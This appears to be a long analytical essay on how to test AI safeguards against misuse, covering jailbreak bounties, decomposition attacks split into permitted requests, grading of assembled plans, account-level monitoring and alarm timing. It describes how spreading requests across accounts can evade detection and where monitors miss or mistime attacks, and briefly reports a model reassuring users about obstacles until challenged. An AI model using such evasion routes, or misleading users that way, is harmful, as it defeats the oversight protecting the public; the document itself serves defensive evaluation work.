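| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

On every question except the second, the jailbroken answers contained fewer of the expected details than the helpful-only ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but cautions that participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores fit that explanation. On six of the eight questions, the average passing answer was no more than 0.2 points above the pass mark, and on the last question the average equaled the pass mark. An attacker who needed a better answer would have kept going, and nobody knows how much the answer would have improved.

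The pass marks were also uneven. An answer to question 6 could pass with 42% of the details in a typical unguarded answer, while question 2 required 91%. Some of the helpful-only model's answers to question 2 may have fallen below that mark, in which case failing the question would not prove that the safeguards had withheld anything.

Matching details doesn't require an expert to mark every answer, and a detail that recurs across many answers is less likely to be a random invention. But the rubric measures how closely an answer resembles what the unguarded model would have written. A mistake the model makes every time becomes part of the rubric, and an attacker who finds a different method that works may get few points. An answer can also pass despite an error that would ruin the result, because the score counts matching details.

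A grader also has to separate what the model contributed from what the attacker already had. One of the four winners passed the last question only by putting parts of the answer in the prompt, which is one reason Anthropic considered that jailbreak a borderline case. A grader who looked only at the output could have credited the model with details the participant supplied.

### Grading a plan written with a jailbreak

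Anthropic has also graded a whole plan that people wrote with help from a jailbroken model, in a trial described in an appendix to the ASL-3 report. The trial is a direct precedent for scoring safeguards by the assembled result.

Anthropic recruited 24 people with backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology, and asked them to write a detailed, end-to-end plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model with a button that applied a jailbreak an expert red teamer had recently developed. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans using a rubric prepared in advance.

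The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the other two groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak badly degraded the model's abilities, but warns against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

The two comparison groups make this result much easier to interpret than a single score would be. The internet group shows what the attackers could do without the model, and the helpful-only group shows that the model could help them substantially without safeguards.

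Grading the whole plan also made the attack look less serious than a per-query test probably would have. Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the button to get relevant virology answers. A test that counted those answers would have recorded successful jailbreaks, but the participants who got the answers still didn't write better plans. In the nine-step example, a per-query test instead understates the threat, because it gives a score of zero to an attacker who finished the task.

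Eight people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also interrupted the guarded group's work, and Anthropic gave that group an extra day to make up for it. If the button was awkward to use, some of the lost performance may be due to the tool rather than the quality of the answers. The trial tested only one jailbreak, which the participants did not have to find and could not improve. People who were free to split up their questions might have done better or worse.

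### Expert scores for the whole plan

Experts can judge whether a plan would work without comparing it to a list of expected details. An early example is the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. The models date from the summer of 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the grading method is still useful.

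Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. The biologists judged whether the science would work and the security experts judged whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues combined the two averages with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other. One team with a model scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which average 2.88, but the team's viability score was 2.37. A team working on the same scenario with only the internet scored 4.25 and 3.00, for a viability score of 3.57.

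The penalty is arguably still too small. A plan with unworkable biology (1) and a flawless operation (9) would score 3, although it could not succeed. If the steps depend on each other, the lowest score, here 1, is often a better guide to the whole plan than any average.

The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference that small. Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so the study partly tested safeguards. No team had an unguarded model, so the result cannot show whether the models were unable to help much or their safeguards prevented them from helping.

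Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two separate scales. Experts who had worked through catastrophic scenarios with a model rated how much it helped them, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the resulting plan was, from 0 to 3. Separate ratings help avoid crediting the model for a plan that is feasible because an expert wrote most of it. The biology experts gave the model a median of 2 for help, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

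A plan gets the top score on the feasibility scale if a "motivated expert" could carry it out without significant changes. That standard is sensible for a trained attacker but too generous for judging what a beginner could do, because a plan may leave out everything an expert would consider obvious. A tester who has specified a beginner as the attacker should ask the graders whether a beginner could follow the plan, or ask real beginners to explain what they would do at each step.

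### Counting the errors that would sink a plan

Anthropic has repeatedly run trials in which people without specialist knowledge plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a version in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps in acquiring a weapon.

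A later trial counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to stop a plan from working. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, and that none of them produced a complete protocol.

Under all-or-nothing grading, all three models would have scored zero. The error count shows that plans written with Mythos Preview were closer to working. But Opus 4.6 had a higher count than its predecessor, which suggests that differences of about one error may be partly chance.

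How much closer depends on who has to follow the plan. Suppose a plan has k fatal errors, and its reader has an independent chance r of noticing and repairing each one. Then

chance that the repaired plan works = r^k

Suppose an expert catches 90% of errors and a beginner catches half. If a plan has seven errors, the expert has a 48% chance of repairing it and the beginner has a chance of less than 1%. If it has four, the expert's chance is about a third higher, at 66%, while the beginner's is eight times higher but still only about 6%. These detection rates are invented, but Anthropic did observe that users who knew how to challenge the newer model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also tended to reassure users about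 practical obstacles until someone questioned it.

Graders need rules for counting errors. They have to count a missing step as an error, because otherwise a vague plan would seem to have few errors. They also need to decide whether one misunderstanding that spoils three steps is one error or three. It also helps to record whether the attacker could discover an error by trying the step, because a mistake that shows up immediately offers less protection than one that appears only at the end.

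### Doing the work

The most convincing way to grade the result is to carry out the task. For a cyberattack, a program can check the end state of a simulated network. For biology, someone has to do the work in a laboratory, and the largest published experiment of this kind suggests that a good written answer can be a poor predictor of what a beginner will manage.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose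 the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI models and 12% without.

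The models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests make the models look better than they are, because experts write the questions in precise technical language and beginners don't know what to ask. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn from video.

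AI models could still help beginners despite this result. So few people finished that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study also used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

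Even this experiment did not test a whole pathway. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not carry the product of one task into the next. The three core tasks were separate exercises, so someone who completed all of them might still have failed to fit them together.

The laboratory result is a reason for testers to ask graders how much a written plan leaves to manual skill, since many beginners would get stuck there.

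### All or nothing, or partial credit

An attacker who has five of the six answers they need may have nothing usable, so all-or-nothing grading suits the purpose of a safeguard test. It also prevents a tester from reporting a high average score for a plan that cannot work. But attackers rarely complete the whole task, so this grading is poor at showing differences between two models or two versions of a safeguard.

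Hong and colleagues found higher completion rates in the AI group for four of the five tasks, most clearly for growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but across all participants none of the differences was statistically significant. The pattern was clearer when they divided four of the tasks into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Their statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people progress further.

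However, partial credit has to be designed before the test, because researchers who choose a measure after collecting the data can, even unintentionally, choose one that happens to show an effect. Hong and colleagues chose an intermediate milestone for each task in advance, but placed the milestones so late that they did little to separate people who had made good early progress from people who had made almost none. The finer division into steps came from an exploratory analysis, so it carries that risk.

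A count of completed steps also exaggerates the danger when the attacker fails at the one step that stops most people. If the task has a fixed order, a tester can reduce this problem by reporting the furthest step the attacker reached without an uncorrected fatal error. If the attacker can do steps in parallel or find another route, graders have to judge what is still missing and how hard it would be to get elsewhere.

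A sensible compromise is to judge the safeguard by whether attackers completed the task and use partial credit to show how close they came. A developer should respond very differently to attackers who were one correctable mistake from finishing than to attackers who were nowhere near it.

### Keeping graders from knowing the answer

Graders who know that a plan came from the unguarded model may look harder for signs of danger, and graders employed by the developer may hope to find the guarded model's plan harmless. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before assessment, so the people measuring them did not know who had used AI. Most of the measurements also came from instruments, so they depended less on opinion.

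Hiding the source of a written plan is harder, because AI models have recognisable writing styles. The tester could have participants fill in a fixed template in their own words, then ask the graders to guess which plans came from which group. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. In an exercise for the Mythos 5.1 system card, specialists and non-specialists worked with the model on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease, and Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. A safeguard test similarly needs to check whether graders can recognise the guarded model's work.

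In the same card, red teamers graded their own sessions. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning that it added nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. The third expert may have applied a stricter standard, asked worse questions or tried a harder scenario. If all three had scored the same set of plans, Anthropic could have told whether the scores differed because of the graders or because of the sessions.

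Several graders should mark each plan independently before they discuss it. Mouton and colleagues collected initial scores, had the lowest scorer and then the highest explain their scores, and then collected final scores from everyone. The experts mostly agreed from the start, but final scores were on average more than half a point lower than initial ones. That drop was more than twice the difference between the teams with and without an AI model. One late plan was scored without discussion and received the highest score, 5.24. A typical reduction would have put it in second place. Discussion can correct mistakes, but every plan has to go through it, and the tester should publish the scores from before and after.

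A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when few plans succeed. If two graders each passed 5% of plans at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time, because both would usually say no. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agreed on 95% of plans, kappa would be about 0.47, meaning they achieved just under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most of their agreement would come from plans that obviously failed, and they might still disagree about the few that mattered.

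### How far to trust an automated grader

An AI grader can mark thousands of answers, but a model with safeguards may refuse to read dangerous ones. In the eight-question challenge, the grader refused about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated in its announcement that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, so refusals probably changed few results. Anthropic also re-graded the two people who had reached the last question without passing it. However, the 0.26% figure compares the grader only with a rerun of itself and doesn't measure how often a chemist would have agreed with it.

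Small error rates also add up when a participant can keep submitting. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of inadequate answers, and its errors are independent, a participant who submits 40 inadequate answers has a 33% chance of having at least one accepted. An expert should therefore check any result that would count as a completed task.

Early results from comparing an automated grader with experts are encouraging. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had 11 models write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, their grader scored the instructions about as accurately as human experts did, but they say a more rigorous study is needed to be confident of this.

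Persaud and colleagues also identify the order of the steps and the clarity of the instructions as unsolved problems in their rubrics. Both matter more for a plan that a beginner has to follow from start to finish than for a single fact. An automated grader could reasonably discard the many attempts that are missing an essential step, provided experts check a sample of what it discards. Experts would still need to judge whether the remaining plans would work.

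## Which defences should be running, and when has the attacker been stopped?

Two testers could grade results by the same standard and still disagree about the safeguards if only one let the developer ban accounts during the test. This matters less in per-query scoring, where each request tests only the model and its filters. A campaign can last long enough for the developer to notice a pattern, investigate the account and close it. A test scored by completion therefore measures the whole deployment, and its result is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which defences were running.

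### From one exchange to a whole account

Filters act on a single exchange. Anthropic's first filters checked requests and answers separately, and they missed answers that looked harmless without the request. The newer ones judge each answer with the request that produced it, and Anthropic reports that this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human red-teaming. Judging forty messages together might help more, but the developer would have to keep track of the user.

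Account-level monitoring looks for misuse across all of a user's conversations. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries to find accounts whose behaviour breaks its rules only when viewed as a whole. It uses this method to look for harmful cyber activity and to monitor sessions where Claude operates a computer. It can warn users or close their accounts, and it tries to block fraudulent sign-ups.

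OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, which are quite different from a technical project split into harmless questions. The company also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse a wider range of their requests when those requests have both harmless and harmful uses.

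An attacker's earlier requests can therefore change the answer to the next one. A tester who sends every request from a fresh account, or directly to the model, will miss this effect. OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without its production safeguards and acknowledges that they measure only one layer of protection. DecompBench has a similar limit because it scores how an agent handles separate requests, not whether a provider would have connected them.

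Other controls apply before the attacker sends the first request. OpenAI said before Astra's release that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. If the test is meant to represent a stranger with an ordinary paid account, the red teamer should not have that access.

| Defence | What it acts on | How a test can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | One exchange | The red teamer has an account with reduced filtering |
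| Monitoring across conversations | One account's history | Every request comes from a new account, or the test lasts an afternoon |
| Bans | An account, and sometimes the same person's other accounts | The developer exempts red teamers |
| Identity checks | The person who signs up | The developer supplies the accounts |
| Retraining on new attacks | Every user | The developer freezes the system during the test |

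### Exempting testers from bans

A developer has good reasons to exempt red teamers from bans. A ban would interrupt a skilled person the developer is paying and prevent it from finding out what else that person could have achieved. But if a red teamer finishes a task on an account that the developer would normally have closed halfway through, the result overstates what an outsider could do.

In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic said it would run its monitoring classifiers on its bounty systems to see how well they identify people who bypass its defences. These classifiers work after the exchange, so they can be slower and more powerful than filters that must respond in real time. Testing them on bounty participants is a good way to find out whether they would have flagged an attacker. The test would be less informative about attackers who never bypass a filter, and flagging an attacker doesn't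 stop them until the company acts on it.

One compromise is to let the red teamer continue but record when the ban would have taken effect. The tester can then grade what the red teamer had at that moment and what they had at the end. The first grade estimates what an outsider could get from one account, and the difference between the two shows how much the ban would have helped. But this method can't show how an attacker would respond to being locked out. Some would give up and others would open a new account, so the tester should also run some campaigns with real bans.

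A test can make the opposite mistake, understating the danger, by assuming that the attacker has only one account. In the nine-step example, an attacker who spread the four refused requests over several accounts might have only one refusal on each, too few to trigger a review.

Brown and colleagues also assume a single account in their detection experiment. They argue that switching accounts is harder than it sounds because each new account takes time and may need a new payment method or proof of identity, and the switching itself can look suspicious. They suggest that AI companies could borrow from the rules that make banks verify their customers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A completion test could measure how well these defences work if its rules allow red teamers to try switching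 accounts.

### How visible the pattern is

Brown and colleagues compared detection of split requests and jailbreaks by testing how well a filter could distinguish requests from two sources. The harmful requests came from dangerous biology questions that guarded models refuse, and the harmless ones came from WMDP questions, which the models answer.

The results are AUC (area under the curve) scores. AUC is the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect filter gets 1.

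Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for split requests, which is not much better than guessing. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts, the AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for split requests. This test favoured the defender, because the same attacker model wrote all the attacks, and a real developer would not have training examples so similar to the attacks it faces.

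They next tried judging users instead of requests. Each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 requests. The trained filter scored every request, and a second model then read up to 30 of the most suspicious together and decided whether the user was harmful. When the second model was Llama Guard again, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Recognising a purpose behind 30 requests evidently takes more ability than scoring them one at a time, so a developer may need an expensive model for this job. Adaptive attackers still degraded detection.

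An AUC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen harmless user would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmful one about one time in seven. Detection could be easier in a real service, because the harmless users in the experiment asked questions derived from WMDP, while most real customers never ask about hazardous subjects. Customers who do, such as biology students and laboratory staff, would be the hard cases.

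Brown and colleagues say a defender succeeds by flagging an attacker before they complete the task. But they tested the detector on randomly drawn histories, so the AUC doesn't measure how much of a task an attacker would have finished before being flagged.

### Alarms that come at the wrong time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a newer benchmark from the University of Oxford, covers timing. The researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and ran 17 monitor set-ups on them. The main set of split tasks has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. Other transcripts cover prompt injection.

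A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside what the researchers call the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to 68, so an alarm at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

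Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to raise alarms on at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The table shows how four set-ups did on split tasks. The same AI model was the monitor in all four.

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the requests, with the whole conversation visible | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
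| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation visible | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that the monitor first extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The set-up with the best AUC in the table had the worst timing. The figures in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the same harmless transcripts they used for scoring. When they set the thresholds on separate transcripts, the share of alarms inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

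These results are less worrying for a safeguard test than they look, because nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, and an early alarm still stops the attacker if it leads to a ban. Some were also only slightly early. The second monitor in the table often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, and starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of the five set-ups examined by 14 to 27 percentage points.

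But early alarms are harder to act on. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation. A reviewer would have no grounds to ban that account, and an honest user might take the same first steps.

Pramod and colleagues also made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses instead of carrying on. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most of the models tested. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong, which is reasonable if the developer wants to know when to interrupt an agent. But the alarms can still help a developer investigate users, because a harmful request is evidence of an attack even if the model refused it.

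One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and other AI models labelled where the harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time, so some alarms may count as early only because of where the labeller marked the start of the harm. No attacker tried to evade the monitors. Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a developer could connect requests from several sessions or accounts.

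### The step reached when someone acts

A tester should therefore record which step the attacker had reached when the alarm sounded, and which step they had reached when someone acted on it. The time available to act is

time to respond = needed steps still missing × time per step

Suppose that in the nine-step example, the alarm sounds on day 8, when the attacker has adequate help with three of the six steps they need. The attacker completes another step every two days, so the developer has six days to respond. If staff close the account after one day, the attacker still lacks three steps. If they take four days, the attacker lacks only one, and if they take a week, the attacker has all six. A report that the monitor "detected the campaign" would be true in all three cases.

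An agent may finish a harmful task before a human can review it. The split tasks in DecompBench took about six requests each, which an agent could carry out in minutes. In the Oxford benchmark, the harm window for a split task is typically about ten messages long. A monitor can prevent such attacks from being completed only if it can interrupt the agent automatically.

Developers can also improve their filters during a campaign. Anthropic says it can often respond to a new jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its filters. Training a new filter takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, although deploying it can take days. An attacker who relies on a jailbreak for two weeks might therefore lose it partway through, which can't happen in a test where the filters stay fixed. This is less of a risk for an attacker who relies on permitted answers, because the company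 retrains its filters in response to attacks it has recognised.

A ban doesn't erase what the attacker has already learned, so they may finish elsewhere if another model can explain the missing step. The tester can check this by giving the red teamer's notes to someone who has only the baseline tools and seeing whether that person can complete the task. If they can, the ban came too late, even though the attacker had not finished when it took effect.

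A late alarm can still be useful when the harm takes longer than the campaign. Someone who finishes a weapon plan on day 14 may need months to build the weapon, so an alarm on day 20 would give the company time to alert the police. The safeguards would still have failed to withhold help, so the tester should report the completed plan as well as the later alarm. A late alarm may not help after a data theft, because nobody can recover the stolen data.

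### Honest users who set off the alarm

Bans, like refusals, can be too broad, so the result has to include the false-alarm rate among ordinary users, measured with the same monitor and threshold that the red teamers faced.

The 10% false-positive allowance in the Oxford benchmark is useful for comparing monitors but far too high for banning people. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers, and its monitor flags nine of them. If it also flags 10% of honest users, that is about 100,000 innocent people, and roughly one flag in 11,000 is correct. If it flags 0.1% of honest users, that is about 1,000 people. Reviewers could check them all, but an automatic ban would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

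The example involves both a false-positive rate, which is the share of honest users that the monitor flags, and precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. When Brown and colleagues set their user-level detector to catch 90% of harmful users, its precision was between 13% and 19%. Their results list 81% to 87% as the false-positive rate, but those figures are 100% minus the precision. Most flags were therefore wrong, but the detector did not necessarily flag most honest users. Precision also falls as attackers become rarer, and they are presumably much rarer among real customers than in the experiment.

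The share of requests that are wrongly refused differs from the share of users who are affected. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newer filters refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If these errors were spread at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal, so a developer could not reasonably ban people after a single refusal. Requiring three refusals would reduce that person's chance of being banned to about 1.4%.

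In practice the errors will cluster among certain users. A virologist may trigger a biology filter every week and soon reach three blocks, while a novelist may never trigger it. An average over all users would hide this, because virologists are a small share of users. A tester could recruit honest specialists to work on legitimate projects for the same length of time as the red teamers, then report how many specialists the developer blocked, investigated or banned.

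## What would a rule that credits completion look like?

None of the bounties or leaderboards described so far has a pass rule for completed pathways. The rule below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It counts a campaign as a success if all of these are true:

- Every needed step reaches the pass mark that the tester set for it before the test. A needed step is one that people resembling the attacker mostly failed with the baseline tools.
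- Independent graders judge that this attacker could follow the assembled result from start to finish.
- The attacker used no more time, money, accounts or helper models than the rules allow.
- The attacker got the last needed answer before the developer cut off access.

"Mostly failed" needs a number, such as fewer than one in five people completing the step. Clymer and colleagues suggest one option that is close to requiring every step to pass. They would sort harmful requests into stages of activity and score each red teamer by the stage in which they fulfilled the fewest requests, so that nobody could score well by collecting only easy answers.

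To judge the safeguards, the tester runs many campaigns and subtracts what attackers achieve without the guarded model:

added completions = share of campaigns completed with the guarded model − share completed with the baseline tools

This subtraction is still needed when the score leaves out the easy steps. Suppose half of the baseline group can do each of two steps, so the score leaves out both. If success at the two steps is independent, only a quarter of the group can do both. A model that explains both steps helps the other three quarters, but only a comparison of whole campaigns would show it.

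The safeguards pass if added completions stay below a tolerance set in advance and honest users rarely get blocked. The number of campaigns limits how strict that tolerance can be. If none of ten campaigns succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Requiring every step to pass also magnifies grading errors. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels and found that the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If graders missed adequate answers at that rate, independently at each step, they would reject at least one answer in 55% of completed three-step pathways. Experts should therefore review near misses as well as passes, or the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

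### Two submissions

Suppose a harmful task has five steps, and a developer's bounty asks one question about each. This assumption favors attackers who use decomposition, because a real bounty's questions may not all belong to one task. Weak tools are enough for steps 1 and 2, so the needed steps are 3, 4 and 5.

Submission A is a single prompt that gets good answers to every question except the one about step 4. Submission B is a log of 30 ordinary requests, all of which the system allowed, and its answers together cover all five steps.

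Neither submission would win OpenAI's 2026 prize, which requires one prompt that gets answers to all five questions. OpenAI could give either submission a discretionary award for a partial win, but a reviewer might decide that B has nothing to reward because it contains no jailbreaking prompt.

The several-prompts prize is harder to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for answers to all ten questions "with multiple jailbreak prompts." If the prize is scaled down to five questions, A fails because it missed one. B has all the answers, but the rules do not define a jailbreak prompt. B wins if the term covers any prompt that helps to answer a forbidden question, but if a jailbreak prompt has to get past a safeguard that would otherwise have blocked the request, B used none and does not win.

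The main challenge required a clean chat and no moderation, but the sentence about several prompts does not repeat either condition, so it is also unclear whether they apply there. Nor is it clear whether a team could combine several replies into one answer, as B does. OpenAI could have settled all of this by stating in one sentence whether permitted requests count.

A works on 80% of the questions, so it is a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's threshold, which Timm and colleagues set at about 75%. B falls outside their test because the test uses only fixed prompts.

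Under the completion rule, A fails because the attacker still can't do step 4. B succeeds if its answers work together and the attacker finishes within the allowance and before a ban.

| Rule | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | No prize; discretionary award possible | No prize; discretionary award possible but doubtful |
| OpenAI, 2025 prize for several prompts | No prize | Unclear |
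| Timm and colleagues, three-quarters threshold | Universal jailbreak | Outside the test |
| Completion rule | Not complete | Complete, if the result works and the attacker finished in time |

Whether A fails depends on which question it missed, so a score of four out of five is not enough to apply the rule. If the prompt had failed on step 1 or 2 instead, weak tools would have supplied the missing step and A could have completed the task too. A sensible red teamer with A's prompt would also try to get step 4 from a few harmless-looking questions. The completion rule rewards that combination, which a real attacker would presumably try, while a single-prompt prize gives the red teamer no clear reason to attempt it.

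### Adding up the purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has used a similar rule to test controls on radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many states license companies to buy these materials for uses such as medicine and construction. An international scale divides quantities of these materials into five categories. Category 1 quantities are the most dangerous, while those in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury. GAO's investigators posed as buyers and checked whether separate purchases could add up to a more dangerous category.

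Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that a company that existed only on paper had obtained a genuine licence. Two suppliers then agreed to sell it machines that together contained a category 3 quantity. Investigators withdrew a second application, in another state, after officials there said they would visit the company's office.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a repeat test with three fictitious companies. Officials refused to license two of them, but the third got a licence and commitments for two category 3 purchases. Together, these made a category 2 quantity, at least ten times the amount that can cause permanent injury. The controls worked two times out of three if we count applications, but the outcome was that one impostor was in a position to obtain a quantity that should have triggered much stricter security checks.

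The comparison with permitted answers is imperfect. The investigators used deception to exceed what their licence allowed, so a seller who checked with the regulator could have caught them. An attacker who asks ordinary questions may make no single request that a similar check would catch. Quantities of material are also much easier to add up than instructions.

The two agencies disagreed about the end state even though they agreed on a scale. On the day of the 2007 testimony, NRC (2007) responded that the resulting device would expose people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan. Kutz and his colleagues had relied on the international definition of category 3, which existed before the test, so NRC could dispute how much the result mattered but not whether the total reached the threshold. An AI tester who used an end state defined by someone else would have the same protection.

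Kutz and colleagues also said that with patience and money they could have accumulated more, potentially enough for category 2. A completion rule should give no credit for that kind of extrapolation. Theirs turned out to be reasonable, but only the later test showed that.

The tests also show that a tester can stop short of the harm. In 2007 the investigators bought nothing, because they were mainly testing licensing, saw no need for the expense, and had nowhere safe to store the material. In a later test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators paid two sellers for category 3 shipments and refused them at delivery, which answers the objection that a commitment is not a sale. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, a third order failed because the fraud was discovered.

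NRC reacted quickly to the first test. It suspended licensing on 1 June 2007 and, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), issued stricter guidance on vetting applicants 11 days later. It was slower to deal with accumulation. In 2009 its staff recommended tracking category 3 materials, partly because buyers could combine them, but the commissioners split two to two. GAO still listed its main recommendation from the 2022 test as open in March 2026. AI developers could easily make the same choice, since blocking one bad answer is simpler than noticing when forty acceptable answers together complete a harmful task.

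### Paying for a completed pathway

A bounty that paid only for completion would attract few people. If a campaign takes 160 hours and has a 10% chance of winning $50,000, the expected pay is about $31 an hour, with a 90% chance of earning nothing.

Discretionary partial awards don't help much, because a team can't plan around an amount it doesn't know. Equal payment for each needed step would encourage teams to complete the easy steps and stop. A scale that pays more for each additional step is better. With three needed steps, the developer might pay a total of $5,000 for one, $20,000 for two and $50,000 for a complete result that works, so more than half of the money would depend on the last step.

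Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty participants earn money only for requests they fulfil. Wages suit long campaigns, since the developer carries most of the risk of failure. The researchers also advise against giving red teamers company shares, because someone who profits from a release has a reason not to find a problem that would stop it.

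The rule would have to cover duplicate reports, but bounties for universal jailbreaks have the same problem. Timm and colleagues found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among 500 attacks that an expert had assembled from the same 67 building blocks. Paying $50,000 for each would cost about $19 million, and the developer would probably learn very little from the last few hundred. OpenAI avoided this in its April 2026 bounty by offering the full prize only for the first success.

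Two teams might complete the same pathway with different questions. If both succeeded because nobody was looking across conversations, the second report reveals no new weakness. It still has some value because the time the second team took helps show whether the first was unusually lucky. A reasonable compromise is to pay the full prize for the first completion and a smaller fixed fee for a later one with a complete log.

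The worst arguments would probably be about the baseline. Once a developer's staff have seen a winning answer, they can search for its exact terms and may well find the same information online, but that doesn't show that an attacker would have known what to search for. A developer that disputes a needed step should have to find someone who resembles the attacker, has not seen the answer, and can complete the step with the baseline tools in the time allowed. The rules should also name those tools and their versions. Otherwise, the developer could use a model released during the test to deny a prize that someone had already earned.

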